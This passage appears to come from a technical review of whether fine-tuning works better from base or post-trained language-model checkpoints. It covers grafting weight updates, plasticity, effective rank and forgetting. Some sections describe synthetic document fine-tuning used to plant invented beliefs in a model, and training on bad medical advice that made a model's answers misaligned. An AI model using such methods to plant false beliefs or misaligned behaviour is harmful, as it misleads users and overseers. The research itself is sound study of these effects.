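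In *LawInstruct*, Niklaus, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared the same two starting points for legal training. They turned 58 legal datasets into 12 million instruction examples and trained T5 and Flan-T5 in four sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Their main training mixture was half legal examples and half general examples from the Flan collection. They also trained Flan-T5 on each half separately. The table gives scores on LegalBench, a set of 162 legal reasoning tasks. "Base" refers only to model size.

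| Size | T5, mixed data | Flan-T5, no further training | Flan-T5, legal data only | Flan-T5, general data only | Flan-T5, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 29.5 | 20.8 | 11.1 | 32.8 | 31.5 |
| Base | 36.2 | 31.4 | 20.9 | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| XL | 40.3 | 48.3 | 46.2 | 57.0 | 59.1 |
| XXL | 51.4 | 33.5 | 53.1 | 60.4 | 60.0 |

After training on the mixture, Flan-T5 beat T5 at every size, although the difference at the smallest size was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). At the XL size, Flan-T5 scored higher before this training than T5 did after it.

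However, the result is weak evidence about how well the models learn law. Each model trained on 128,000 examples (2,000 batches of 64), of which about 64,000 were general instructions. Flan-T5 had already been instruction-tuned on a collection of about 15 million examples, so the comparison partly measures its extra practice in following instructions.

Fine-tuning on legal data alone lowered Flan-T5's score at three of the four sizes. Niklaus and colleagues suspect that the instructions in their legal datasets differ too much from Flan's. The largest model improved, but its starting score of 33.5 looks suspiciously low, because other researchers had measured 60.1 for the same model. Training may have corrected a problem with how it answered the test. Adding legal examples to the general ones changed the score by between −1.3 and +4.1 points, so the general examples probably account for most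 of the improvement.

### Learning questions before documents

An earlier stage can also help by teaching a model how it will later need to use new material. To add recent facts to a model, developers usually train it on documents first and on questions and answers afterwards. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, tried the reverse order with the base Llama-2 models. They trained the models on questions and answers about 1,720 film articles, then on Wikipedia articles about 256 different films, all from 2023. They then tested the models with questions about those 256 films.

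| Training | Correct answers, 7B | Correct answers, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| New articles | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| Other and new articles, then questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Questions, then new articles | 28.6% | 49.7% |
| Questions mixed with their own articles, then new articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |

Training on questions before the new articles raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score by 8 points but the 7-billion-parameter model's by only 1. The gain was much larger when training also included the articles that answered the practice questions. Those additional articles alone can't explain the larger gain, because the 7-billion-parameter model scored only 26.9% when it trained on them without questions before training on the new articles. Forgetting doesn't explain why the usual order, with questions after the new articles, gave weaker results either. When Jiang and colleagues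 mixed the new articles into the question stage to prevent forgetting, the score stayed at 30.2%.

The benefit carried over between subjects. When the practice questions and articles came from fields other than film, the smaller model answered 36.9% of the film questions correctly, compared with 23.6% in the usual order. In a separate test on invented biographies, training on questions earlier raised its score from 29.6% to 58.1%.

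Despite the paper's title, its instruction tuning was far narrower than the post-training of a chat model, since it consisted of short factual questions in the same form as the test. The experiment shows that a fine-tuning stage can make the next one more effective if it teaches a skill the next one needs. It doesn't show that a general chat model would learn from documents better than its base model.

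### A near tie in a larger pipeline

*Intern-S1* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, August 2025) describes a test closer to current practice. The laboratory planned to train an existing open model on 5 trillion more tokens, more than half of them scientific, and then apply supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. To choose a starting point, it fine-tuned both the base and tuned versions of a small model, with and without continued pretraining first.

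Starting from the instruction-tuned model rather than the base model gave an advantage only on coding. The Intern-S1 team suggests that where post-training had mainly brought out abilities the base model already had, further fine-tuning could do the same from either starting point, so the tuned model kept an advantage only where post-training had added new skills. The team guesses that this model's post-training had added coding skill, but did not test this.

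The team also measured token entropy on a set of mathematics prompts before reinforcement learning. It was 0.19 for the base model after fine-tuning and 0.15 for the tuned model after continued pretraining and fine-tuning. Only the tuned model had continued pretraining, so the difference can't be attributed to the starting point alone. The difference is also small compared with the drop that Runze Liu and colleagues saw after very long SFT, though they used a different model and different prompts.

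The team concluded that starting from the tuned model was acceptable and slightly better overall. The tuned model had been through an extra round of post-training and still nearly tied with the base model on everything except coding, which is evidence against a large loss of plasticity. But continued pretraining may have erased part of the effect of that extra round, and the fine-tuning that followed may have given the base model much of what it lacked.

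### Learning on the base model and grafting

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Shadow-FT* by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models on 2,000 general instruction examples chosen for quality and variety. They compared training the tuned model directly with training its base model on the same examples and adding the resulting weight update to the tuned model. They used both ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains small added matrices. The LoRA results for the tuned model Qwen-3-4B were as follows.

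| | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.8 | 66.4 | 63.7 |
| Direct training | 71.2 | 59.6 | 61.1 |
| Graft | 75.9 | 69.7 | 65.0 |

Direct training made the model worse in all three areas, while the graft improved all three. But how much harm direct training did depended on the training method. When all the weights were fine-tuned, it lowered the mathematics average by 0.9 points instead of 2.6, and the graft left the average almost unchanged at 73.7.

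Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on many other models. These are some of their overall averages, which combine ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA.

| Tuned model | Before training | Direct training | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 74.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 51.5 | 44.6 | 52.6 |
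| Falcon3-10B | 57.0 | 60.1 | 59.7 |
| Yi-6B | 21.5 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

The graft beat direct training for 11 of the 13 models in the full set. The exceptions were Falcon3-10B and Yi-6B, so the paper's claim that grafting wins consistently is slightly too strong. Both methods improved Llama-3.1-8B by nearly the same amount. Direct training was 0.2 points ahead with ordinary fine-tuning, and the graft was 0.6 points ahead with LoRA.

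Grafting improved all 13 models, but usually by only one or two points. Direct training lowered the average for seven of them, in two cases by no more than 0.1 points. Where grafting did much better than direct training, most of the gap came from direct training's losses. In the clearest case, Gemma-3-4B, grafting gained about 1 point while direct training lost almost 7.

Some of the gains are also less certain than the losses. The mathematics average includes AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems. On Qwen-3-4B, the graft raised the AIME score from 18.9 to 28.9, about two thirds of its gain in mathematics. On the other six tests, the average was 82.9 before training, 79.9 after direct training and 83.7 after grafting. Without AIME, the harm from direct training is still clear, but the graft's gain shrinks to less than a point.

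Grafting works at all because post-training changes the weights relatively little. Wu and colleagues measured the difference between each base model and its tuned version as

total absolute difference in weights ÷ (total size of base weights + total size of tuned weights)

The result is 0 for identical models and at most 1. It was about 0.016 for Llama-3.1-8B and below 0.05 for every pair tested. An update learned on one checkpoint therefore still roughly fits the other. But small differences in weights can produce large differences in behaviour, so this figure alone doesn't guarantee that a graft will work.

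### RE-Adapt, an earlier form of grafting

Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), in *RE-Adapt*, had already used a similar method to teach tuned models from plain documents. They trained base models on news articles from 2020, then combined two weight updates:

final weights = base weights + α × news update + β × (tuned weights − base weights)

If α and β are both 1, the base weights cancel and the result is the tuned model plus the news update, which is an ordinary graft. Fleshman and Van Durme set both to 0.5, so the final model had half of the news update and half of post-training. They scored answers by how much of the reference answer appeared in them. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

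| | Questions about the news | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9 | 10 |
| Base model trained on news | 12 | 10 |
| Tuned model | 33 | 46 |
| Tuned model trained on news | 38 | 39 |
| RE-Adapt | 46 | 52 |

Direct training taught the tuned model something about the news but lowered its score on unrelated questions. RE-Adapt improved both scores, although the improvement on unrelated questions depends on the scoring method. When an answer had to contain the exact reference answer, the original tuned model scored 34 on those questions, the directly trained model scored 22, and the RE-Adapt model scored 34.

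The scaling makes it hard to tell how much the choice of starting checkpoint mattered. Fleshman and Van Durme found that Llama-3 answered unrelated questions better when they reduced the strength of its post-training, without training it on anything new. Part of RE-Adapt's advantage over direct training may come from this reduction. But grafting doesn't depend on it, since Wu and colleagues got their main results with both updates at full strength.

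### When the base model keeps its own weights

In most of these grafting experiments, the final model is the tuned model plus a weight update obtained by training the base model. The results are therefore not evidence that a base model is a better starting point.

Wu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B on 1,000 medical reasoning examples, and this time they scored the trained base model too. They then grafted in the opposite direction, adding the update learned on the tuned model to the base model, so the quality of an update can be separated from the effect of the weights it is added to. The table gives average scores on five medical tests.

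| Weight update | Added to the base model | Added to the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 32.2 |
| Learned on the base model | 30.1 | 34.9 |
| Learned on the tuned model | 29.2 | 31.4 |

As in the invented example, the models rank differently by final score and by gain. The tuned model scores higher, 31.4 to 30.1, so it is the better choice for a developer who simply trains one checkpoint and deploys it. But the base model gained half a point while the tuned model lost almost a point, so the base model is more adaptable if adaptability means improvement.

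The update learned on the base model helped both checkpoints, and the update learned on the tuned model helped neither. The tuned weights benefited most from the base model's update, so the problem was the update that training on the tuned model produced, rather than the weights' resistance to change. The evidence is thin, however, because the model is very small, several scores were close to chance, and differences of less than a point could easily be noise.

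Fleshman and Van Durme also report results for trained base models. On questions about the news, direct training raised the tuned model's score by 5 points for Llama-3, 11 for Gemma and 7 for Mistral, and the base model's score by 3, 8 and 5 points. The tuned models also had higher final scores. Some of the tuned models' advantage may be because base models are poor at answering questions in the expected form, so their scores understate what they learned.

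The following table puts the comparisons together.

| Study | Model | New task | Winner | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | T5 and Flan-T5 | Single language tasks | Tuned start | Practice on similar tasks |
| Niklaus and colleagues | T5 and Flan-T5, four sizes | Law | Tuned start, but no significant difference at the smallest size | Half the training data were general instructions |
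| Jiang and colleagues | Llama-2, 7B and 70B | Facts from new articles | Question training first | Practice questions had the same form as the test |
| *Intern-S1* | A small model | More pretraining, then fine-tuning | Near tie, tuned start ahead on coding | Later training may have evened out the starts |
| Fleshman and Van Durme | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B | News articles | Graft | Half-strength post-training |
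| Wu and colleagues | 13 models, 1B to 32B | 2,000 general instructions | Graft for 11 models | Tests mostly measured abilities the models already had |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Medicine | Graft, then tuned start, then base start | Scores close to guessing |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma-3 and Llama-3.2-Vision, two sizes each | Questions about charts | Graft for three of four models | No scores for the trained base models |

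No study in the table found that a trained base model, used as is, clearly beat a tuned model trained on the same material. Kang and colleagues' work on reinforcement learning is a partial counterexample, since Qwen3-4B-Base often did better without SFT first. But that result concerns a particular SFT stage followed by reinforcement learning, and model developers usually choose their SFT data more carefully than an experimenter who varies it on purpose.

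### Similarity, quality and amount of data

Similarity between the new task and earlier tuning explains much of the early evidence. Flan-T5 had already been trained on many tasks similar to those in its next fine-tuning, and it did worse when the legal instructions differed from the ones in its earlier training. The coding advantage in *Intern-S1* would also fit this explanation if that model's post-training included a lot of useful coding tasks.

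But new data doesn't always help when it resembles the data from earlier tuning. The 2,000 examples in the main Shadow-FT experiment were general instructions, the kind of data tuned models have already trained on. Direct training on them still lowered the scores of all three Qwen-3 models. More of the same kind of data can be harmful if it is worse than what the model has already seen.

This would explain why the same 2,000 examples helped some tuned models and harmed others. Qwen-3 models had already learned long reasoning in post-training, so a small set of general answers may have added little. Direct training improved Yi-6B, which started with an average of only 21.5, but harmed Yi-Coder-9B, a programming model from the same family, whose code score dropped from about 62 to 53. These models differ in many ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. A better test would train one tuned model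 on several datasets of different quality for the same task.

Fine-tuning a model on data about a subject can lower its scores in that subject. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B directly on two collections of worked mathematics solutions, its mathematics average fell from 74.5 to 72.6 with one and 72.1 with the other. Grafts learned from the same data raised the average to 75.1 and 75.7. A graft learned from programming examples raised it to 77.4, mostly because of AIME. The subject of the training data therefore explains only part of the change. The examples may also have altered how the model laid out its reasoning or when it stopped.

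Results were very different when the new task supplied something the tuned models lacked. Wu and colleagues used 10,000 examples to train image-reading models to answer questions about charts.

| Tuned model | Before training | Direct training | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4 | 53.5 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41.9 | 60.3 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 22.1 | 74.4 | 74.1 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 30.9 | 79.9 | 80.6 |

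Direct training raised the 11-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 52 points, slightly more than the graft did, so post-training had not left the model unable to learn. Some of the gain may reflect learning the expected answer format, but even that requires the model to change its behaviour. For three of the four models, training on charts at all mattered much more than the choice between direct training and grafting.

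The charts experiment also used five times as many examples, so its result could be due to the amount of data or the novelty of the task. Other results suggest that the amount of data alone doesn't explain it. Longpre and colleagues found that a small dataset favoured the tuned model, because T5 couldn't catch up. In Shadow-FT, a small dataset was enough to harm tuned models. When there is little data, skills from the earlier stage are more valuable if they suit the new task, but the data may also be too limited to teach a model anything that makes up for what it loses. Testing this would require training both checkpoints on the same task with, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

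### Documents and chat format

Developers often have plenty of documents about their field but few examples of good answers. Training a base model on those documents continues its pretraining, whereas an instruction-tuned model has to return to next-token prediction on ordinary text, with no user or request.

In the news experiment, all three tuned models answered more questions about the news after direct training on articles, but Llama-3 and Mistral got worse at answering unrelated questions. Mistral's score on the unrelated questions fell from 33 to 27, while Gemma's stayed at 26. The drop may come partly from losing the habit of answering questions and partly from losing knowledge.

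Jiang and colleagues found that training on documents can quickly disturb a model's answers. They taught Llama-2 a set of questions until it answered nearly all of them correctly, then trained it on the articles that contained the answers. Its accuracy on the same questions fell to about 30%. The articles can't have contradicted what it had learned, since the answers came from them. Mixing questions and articles in the later stage prevented most of this loss and helped the model learn much better from new articles.

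Document format can't be the only explanation. The examples in Shadow-FT were requests with answers, the form that suits tuned models best, yet training them directly still did harm. The base model also began with a lower loss on these examples, even though a chat format might have put it at a disadvantage. Evidently, a tuned model's way of answering can fit a new dataset worse than a base model's broader predictions do.

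That mismatch may explain why the updates differ in quality. If the new answers are shorter, plainer or arranged differently from a tuned model's usual ones, some of the training goes into changing its style. A base model has no strong style to change, so more of its update may concern the content. This would fit the medical experiment, in which the update learned on the tuned model helped neither checkpoint. But Wu and colleagues didn't separate style from content, for example by rewriting the answers in the tuned model's own style before training.

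### Overwriting and inability to learn

Wu and colleagues lean towards an explanation closer to lost plasticity. They compared the training of Qwen3-8B from its base and tuned checkpoints. At the start, the tuned model's loss was 22.6% higher than the base model's, and its gradient was 3.25 times as large. The tuned model's gradient dropped sharply in the first 11 of 61 steps, while the base model's fell more gradually. By the end, the gradients were about equal, but the tuned model's loss was still 2.4% higher. They think post-training makes the model resist the new data and then settle into a rigid state in which it learns little.

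The same figures also fit a model that learns fast. The tuned model began far behind and closed most of the gap in 61 steps. If, for example, the base model's loss fell from 1.00 to 0.80, a reduction of 20%, the tuned model's loss fell from 1.226 to about 0.819, a reduction of 33%. The tuned model's percentage reduction is larger whatever the base model's final loss was, because its disadvantage shrank from 22.6% to 2.4%. Each model saw every example only once, so memorising repeated examples can't explain this larger reduction. One would also expect the gradient to shrink quickly if the model had quickly corrected its largest errors.

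Measured by final loss, the base model is still slightly more plastic. The remaining 2.4% gap may or may not disappear with longer training, but such a small difference in fitting the new data seems unlikely to have caused the much larger losses on other tests.

Overwriting explains those losses better. Qwen3-8B can answer directly or reason at length in writing first. In its reasoning mode, direct training on the 2,000 examples cut its Pass@k by more than 30%, even with many attempts at each problem. The grafted model stayed close to the original. If the examples contained mostly ordinary answers, direct training may have taught the model to stop reasoning at length, whereas a model that had become rigid would have continued to do so.

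The effect of LoRA's rank supports the same conclusion. The rank sets the size of the added matrices, and a higher rank lets training change the model in more ways. Wu and colleagues tried ranks from 4 to 512 on Llama-3.2-1B and found that higher ranks made the directly trained model worse and the grafted model better. They searched four learning rates in this experiment, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the result. If the tuned model's problem were an inability to change, a higher rank should have helped, or at least done no harm.

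A model's score can fall without the model losing ability. When LoRA training lowered Qwen-3-4B's code average by 6.8 points, almost half of the drop came from the part of one benchmark that tests whether a model can work out what a program does when it runs. The score on that part fell from 41.8 to 13.1, while scores on writing programs fell much less. Such a sharp drop in one place could mean that the model had begun to give its answers in a form that the grading program couldn't read. That would still be a side effect of training, but it would be easier to fix than lost programming skill.

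Nutter and colleagues' matched comparison of false beliefs also fits overwriting, since direct training taught the tuned model the new material but damaged it elsewhere. Shadow-FT lacks that matching. Its benchmarks measure general ability after training, not whether the direct and grafted models learned equally from the 2,000 examples, so a graft could look safer partly because it has less effect. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because in the chart results the grafted models learned about as much as the directly trained ones or more.

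All these comparisons treat post-training as a single step. According to Fleshman and Van Durme, for example, the tuned version of Llama-3 had been through SFT, further training on selected answers, reinforcement learning and DPO. Comparing it with its base model shows only the combined effect of these four stages. It can't show which stage made direct training more harmful, whether one stage undid the damage of another, or whether a fifth stage would add to the damage.

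## Experiments that measure a model after every stage

To find out which post-training stage makes a model harder to update, researchers need a checkpoint from after each stage. Most developers release only the base model and the finished tuned model, but every step of Olmo 3 is public. Nutter and colleagues started the same training from different Olmo 3 checkpoints and measured how much unrelated damage it did. Most of the damage appeared once SFT had begun. Yichen Liu, Mingyu Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, built their own chain of stages and tested how well each checkpoint learned a later task. The score on that task fell after each of four added stages.

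### How to test for unrelated damage

Nutter and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning, a way of giving a model a chosen belief or behaviour. Researchers write down what they want the model to accept. Another model then generates thousands of documents written as if it were true, such as news articles and company reports, and the researchers train on these with the ordinary next-token objective. In the Olmo 3 experiment, the documents described an invented AI system with a special concern for animal welfare. Such documents fit most naturally into mid-training, but then every change to them requires repeating post-training. Most researchers therefore take a shortcut and train the already post-trained model on them.

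This shortcut can cause the reality drift described earlier. To measure it, Nutter and colleagues drew up lists of 50 real things, 49 famous fictional ones and 47 that they had made up, such as a company called Orrenhaus Labs. The model has to complete sentences such as "Is Orrenhaus Labs real or fictional? It is". Its belief score is

P(real) ÷ (P(real) + P(fictional))

averaged over seven wordings and several system prompts. Separation is the average score for real things minus the average score for made-up ones. The final Instruct version of Olmo 3 gave real things 94% and made-up ones 22%, a separation of 72 points.

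The formula considers only the two listed answers, and for more than half of the wordings, those answers together usually had less than a 5% chance of coming next. Nutter and colleagues therefore also let the Qwen and Llama models in their other experiments answer freely, and had another model classify the answers. The two methods agreed closely (correlation 0.97), although the differences between models were usually larger with free answers.

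The other test measures decisiveness, which is how strongly a model prefers one item to another, on a scale from 0 to 100. A model can change its preferences completely without losing decisiveness, so a drop means that its choices have moved closer to 50/50. If every pair of items had the same odds, a score of 61 would mean that the model picked its favourite about 81% of the time, and a score of 32 would mean 66%. An earlier LessWrong post that used the measure, *your model organisms might be fried*, found that decisiveness rose with capability in ordinary models and was much lower in most models deliberately trained to misbehave.

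### The same training at different Olmo 3 checkpoints

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model has two post-training branches, Instruct for conversation and Think for long written reasoning. Nutter and colleagues trained the base model and each branch's SFT, DPO and final checkpoints on the animal-welfare documents. They then added each resulting weight update to every checkpoint of its branch. The table shows the results on the two final models.

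| Where the update was learned | Instruct: decisiveness | Instruct: separation | Think: decisiveness | Think: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 61.3 | 72.1 | 33.2 | 34.8 |
| Base model | 63.4 | 69.5 | 35.3 | 32.0 |
| SFT, DPO or final checkpoint | 31.9–44.2 | 41.8–48.7 | 18.0–21.6 | 18.1–20.3 |

Adding an update learned on any of the post-trained checkpoints to the final Instruct model lowered decisiveness by 17 to 29 points, while adding the update learned on the base model did not lower it. The pattern was the same for the SFT and DPO checkpoints, where the base model's update left decisiveness unchanged or slightly higher and the others lowered it by 14 to 27 points.

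Most of the harm occurred between the base model and the SFT checkpoint. The final Instruct model's separation was 21 to 28 points lower when the update was learned after SFT instead of before it. DPO and reinforcement learning can have added at most 7 points to that loss. The update learned at the final Instruct checkpoint left the lowest separation of the three, so a small further increase in harm is possible. On the Think branch, the update learned at the final checkpoint left a separation of about 18.7, between the results for the SFT and DPO checkpoints. The harm therefore didn't grow steadily from stage to stage on that branch, and the differences are small enough to be noise.

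The decisiveness results are more compatible with an effect of later stages. The three post-trained updates differed by up to 12 points on Instruct, but by less than 4 on Think. Even on Instruct, the best of the three was 19 points below the update from the base model.

In Olmo 3, SFT is also the first post-training stage and by far the largest, so this doesn't prove that SFT is a uniquely harmful kind of training. A project that followed much the same recipe used roughly ten times as many examples for SFT as for DPO, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists only about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning in the 7-billion-parameter version. If Olmo 3 had started with a large reinforcement learning stage, the harm might have appeared there instead. Instruction examples alone don't seem to be enough to cause it, since Ettinger and colleagues had already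 included some in mid-training and the base model could still learn the update safely.

One objection to grafting is that moving an update to another checkpoint might itself weaken it. The experiment helps answer this, because an update learned at the SFT checkpoint still did harm when added to the final model. But it is only a partial control, since the SFT checkpoint is probably closer to the final model than the base model is.

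### Weaker lessons and the learning rate

The grafted models also learned less of what the documents were meant to teach. The final Instruct model scored 42.4 out of 100 on the animal-welfare behaviour with the graft and 57.0 after direct training. Its belief in the documents' invented company and AI system was 48% with the graft and 93% after direct training. In open-ended answers, a judge found that belief in none of the grafted model's responses and in 90% of the directly trained model's. The graft may therefore appear safer partly because it changed the model less.

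Chat-format training gives a more extreme example. When Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B directly on bad medical advice, 15.0% of its answers to unrelated questions became misaligned. A graft learned from the same data produced 0.13% at normal strength and 15.8% at three times that strength. The update already contained the harmful behavior but was too weak to show it on the tuned model. At triple strength, the grafted model's answers stayed mostly coherent, whereas the directly trained model lost coherence quickly when the researchers strengthened its update.

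Weaker learning is unlikely to explain the whole difference. On the Think branch, the behaviour scores were much closer (51.0 with the graft and 55.1 after direct training), but decisiveness still differed by at least 14 points. Direct training also did much more damage in the earlier comparison on Qwen3-14B, which matched the two methods by how firmly the model believed five false facts.

In another experiment, the grafted model showed the behaviour more strongly than the directly trained one. Nutter and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen3-14B and instruction-tuned it themselves on 200,000 examples. They trained one model on the animal-welfare documents before instruction tuning and another on the same documents afterwards. They trained a control on only ordinary web text before instruction tuning. To make the grafted model, they took the effect of learning the documents before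 instruction tuning and added it to this control.

| | Animal-welfare behaviour | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 29 | 82 | 18 |
| Documents before instruction tuning | 46 | 92 | 16 |
| Documents after instruction tuning | 66 | 3 | 11 |
| Graft | 72 | 65 | 14 |

One fairly small instruction-tuning stage was enough to make the order of training matter. The model that trained on the documents first hardly drifted, and its belief in made-up things was only 5 points above the control's. But its instruction tuning came last, which may have repaired some of the damage. The graft had no such repair and fell between the other two, with 50% belief in made-up things, compared with 61% after direct training.

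The collapse in mathematics depended heavily on the learning rate. At a fifth of the main rate, the directly trained model still got 87% on GSM8K and scored 57 on behaviour, higher than the model that trained on the documents first. Nutter and colleagues treat this as a trade-off, because the behaviour score was 69 at the main rate with the same random seed. Many developers would accept that trade-off. The 3% in the table therefore reflects an unsuitable learning rate more than the effect of instruction tuning.

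The training data matter too. When the researchers put a marker at the start of each document, the directly trained Qwen models' average belief in made-up things fell from 59% to 28%, but this also weakened the intended behaviour somewhat. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) studied models that, after narrow fine-tuning, contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly. In that study, adding harmless data to training on politically biased economics answers restored the models' consistency to its original level. Adding harmless data doesn't always work, though. Half of the examples in Nutter and colleagues' false-facts training were ordinary documents and conversations, and decisiveness still fell from 65 to 31.

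More post-training doesn't necessarily mean more damage from the next update. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and has been through large-scale reinforcement learning. Direct training on the animal-welfare documents lowered its decisiveness from 67.7 to 56.8, a smaller drop than in Olmo 3 Instruct, and the graft lowered it to 63.4. The smaller drop may have nothing to do with post-training, because the two models differ so much in size and design, and the DeepSeek result comes from a single training run.

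All these experiments measure harmful side effects. They don't compare how fast the checkpoints learned, and if anything the tuned models learned the new material too readily.

### A later task after each of four added stages

Yichen Liu and colleagues measured something closer to plasticity. They trained small language models in a series of SFT stages, mostly with LoRA, and saved a checkpoint after each one. They then trained every checkpoint on a new task with the same small budget and recorded its final score. The main table reports results for one sequence of stages on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

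| Latest stage | Effective rank | Later-task score | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 71.0 | |
| General instructions | 0.71 | 69.4 | −1.6 |
| Mathematics | 0.66 | 66.8 | −2.6 |
| Code | 0.63 | 64.9 | −1.9 |
| Safety and refusals | 0.58 | 60.7 | −4.2 |

This is the most direct evidence that each added stage can make the next one less effective. A loss of 10 points over four stages is large, and the sequence of stages resembles the ones developers use.

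However, the evidence is weak. The paper reads partly as a protocol, with long passages on which checks to run and what their results would mean. The table covers a single sequence and has no error bars. The researchers describe sequences in other orders and a control that gives a model the same amount of general SFT, but their tables include neither.

Without those results, the table can't show whether a stage's effect comes from its type, its position or the total amount of training. Safety training came last and had the largest effect, which could mean that safety data are especially harmful or that any fourth stage would have had a similar effect. Another table in the paper gives later-task scores by type of data, averaged over three seeds. Safety has the lowest score for all five models in that table, ranging from 58.9 for TinyLlama-1.1B to 67.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. This suggests that the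 type of data explains at least part of the final drop.

Forgetting could also explain part of the decline. The mathematics and code stages may have erased skills that the later task needed, so the later checkpoints would have started that task with lower scores. The table has no starting scores or learning curves to rule this out.

Yichen Liu and colleagues followed safety training with a fifth stage, a short refresh on general instructions that used a small fraction of the original training budget. The model's score on later tasks rose from 60.7 to 65.2, which recovered over 40% of what it had lost. An added stage can evidently make a model more adaptable or less, so the number of stages is a poor predictor of adaptability.

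Olmo 3 is a counterexample from a full-scale post-training pipeline. Ettinger and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning from the SFT and DPO checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Think model, and the model that had gone through the extra DPO stage never ended up worse.

### Effective rank as a warning sign

Yichen Liu and colleagues think that repeated post-training squeezes a model's internal signals into fewer and fewer directions. Inside each layer, a model represents a token as a list of *d* numbers, which can be thought of as a point in a space with *d* dimensions. Over many tokens, these points vary more in some directions than in others. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the total variation along direction *i*, then

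effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ) ÷ *d*

The effective rank is 1 if the variation is equal in every direction and close to 0 if nearly all of it lies in a few. With four directions, for example, shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give an effective rank of 0.30.

A low rank could slow down learning if the next task depends on a direction in which the signals hardly vary. In a simplified model with a linear classifier, the number of examples needed to learn such a task is inversely proportional to the variation along that direction, so a quarter of the variation would mean about four times as many examples. Training could instead change the earlier layers to restore the variation, but this risks disturbing other abilities.

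In the table above, effective rank and the later-task score fall together with a correlation of 0.99, but any two quantities that change steadily over five checkpoints will be highly correlated. The refresh stage is better evidence because it raised both, with rank recovering from 0.58 to 0.64. But the additional training on general instructions could have improved the later-task score directly and raised the rank as a by-product.

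SFT doesn't always lower effective rank. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed the open model Tülu-3.1-8B through its three post-training stages. Effective rank rose during SFT, rose again during DPO and fell only during RLVR. They measured the last layer's signal for the last token of ordinary web texts. Yichen Liu and colleagues, who found that SFT lowered effective rank, measured signals for many tokens in several layers, using texts that contained instructions and answers. The different measurements, models or training data could explain the disagreement.

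Models with a higher rank were not always easier to fine-tune, either. Li and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 from different points in pretraining, using two instruction datasets. Checkpoints with more pretraining had higher ranks but were also more sensitive to the choice of dataset. At first, answers from the model tuned on one dataset beat the other model's answers 14% of the time, but after longer pretraining they won only 9% of the time. This fits Springer and colleagues' finding that long pretraining makes models fragile, and it is the opposite of what one would expect if a high rank protected them.

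The drop in rank during RLVR coincided with a loss of variety. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model did better than before on a set of competition problems when it had 16 attempts at each, but worse when it had 256. Losing variety could make another round of reinforcement learning less effective, since training can't reinforce solutions the model no longer produces. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational and didn't run that further round.

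In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested on a larger scale how well rank works as a predictor. They pretrained 108 small models with different batch sizes, learning rates and amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on Python code. The best models tended to have a high effective rank, but many models with an equally high rank did much worse. Rank was also a poor predictor of how much a model would forget. Models pretrained with little weight decay had the lowest ranks, yet after fine-tuning they tended to be the best at predicting ordinary text.

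Kulkarni and colleagues used models with only 4 to 75 million parameters, and they mainly measured the rank of the weights that turn the last layer's signals into token scores. They also measured the rank of the signals themselves, which are the subject of Yichen Liu's hypothesis, and found that it varied little and didn't reliably predict performance. They recommend using rank to understand a training run, not to choose between models.

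A simpler measure of narrowing also ranks the stages inconsistently, even between two sizes of the same model family. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible ways a model could continue at each step, while Olmo 2 models wrote stories. SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 14.9% and 25.6% in the 13-billion-parameter model.

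### Forgetting measured question by question

Forgetting is easier to measure than plasticity, and researchers have measured it for many more models. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) compared nearly 30 trained models with the checkpoints they came from, using 12 benchmarks that cover about 100 subject areas. For each model, it separately counted the questions that went from right to wrong after the training and those that went from wrong to right. An average score doesn't show either count, because newly learned facts offset forgotten ones.

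On multiple-choice questions, some answers change by luck. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among *k* options, the share of questions that should go from right to wrong by chance is

(1 − accuracy before) ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

Suppose a model scores 60% on four-option questions both before and after a training stage, but 12% of the questions go from right to wrong and another 12% go from wrong to right. The average score does not show these changes. Of the 12 points lost, the formula attributes 5.3 to luck and the remaining 6.7 to real forgetting.

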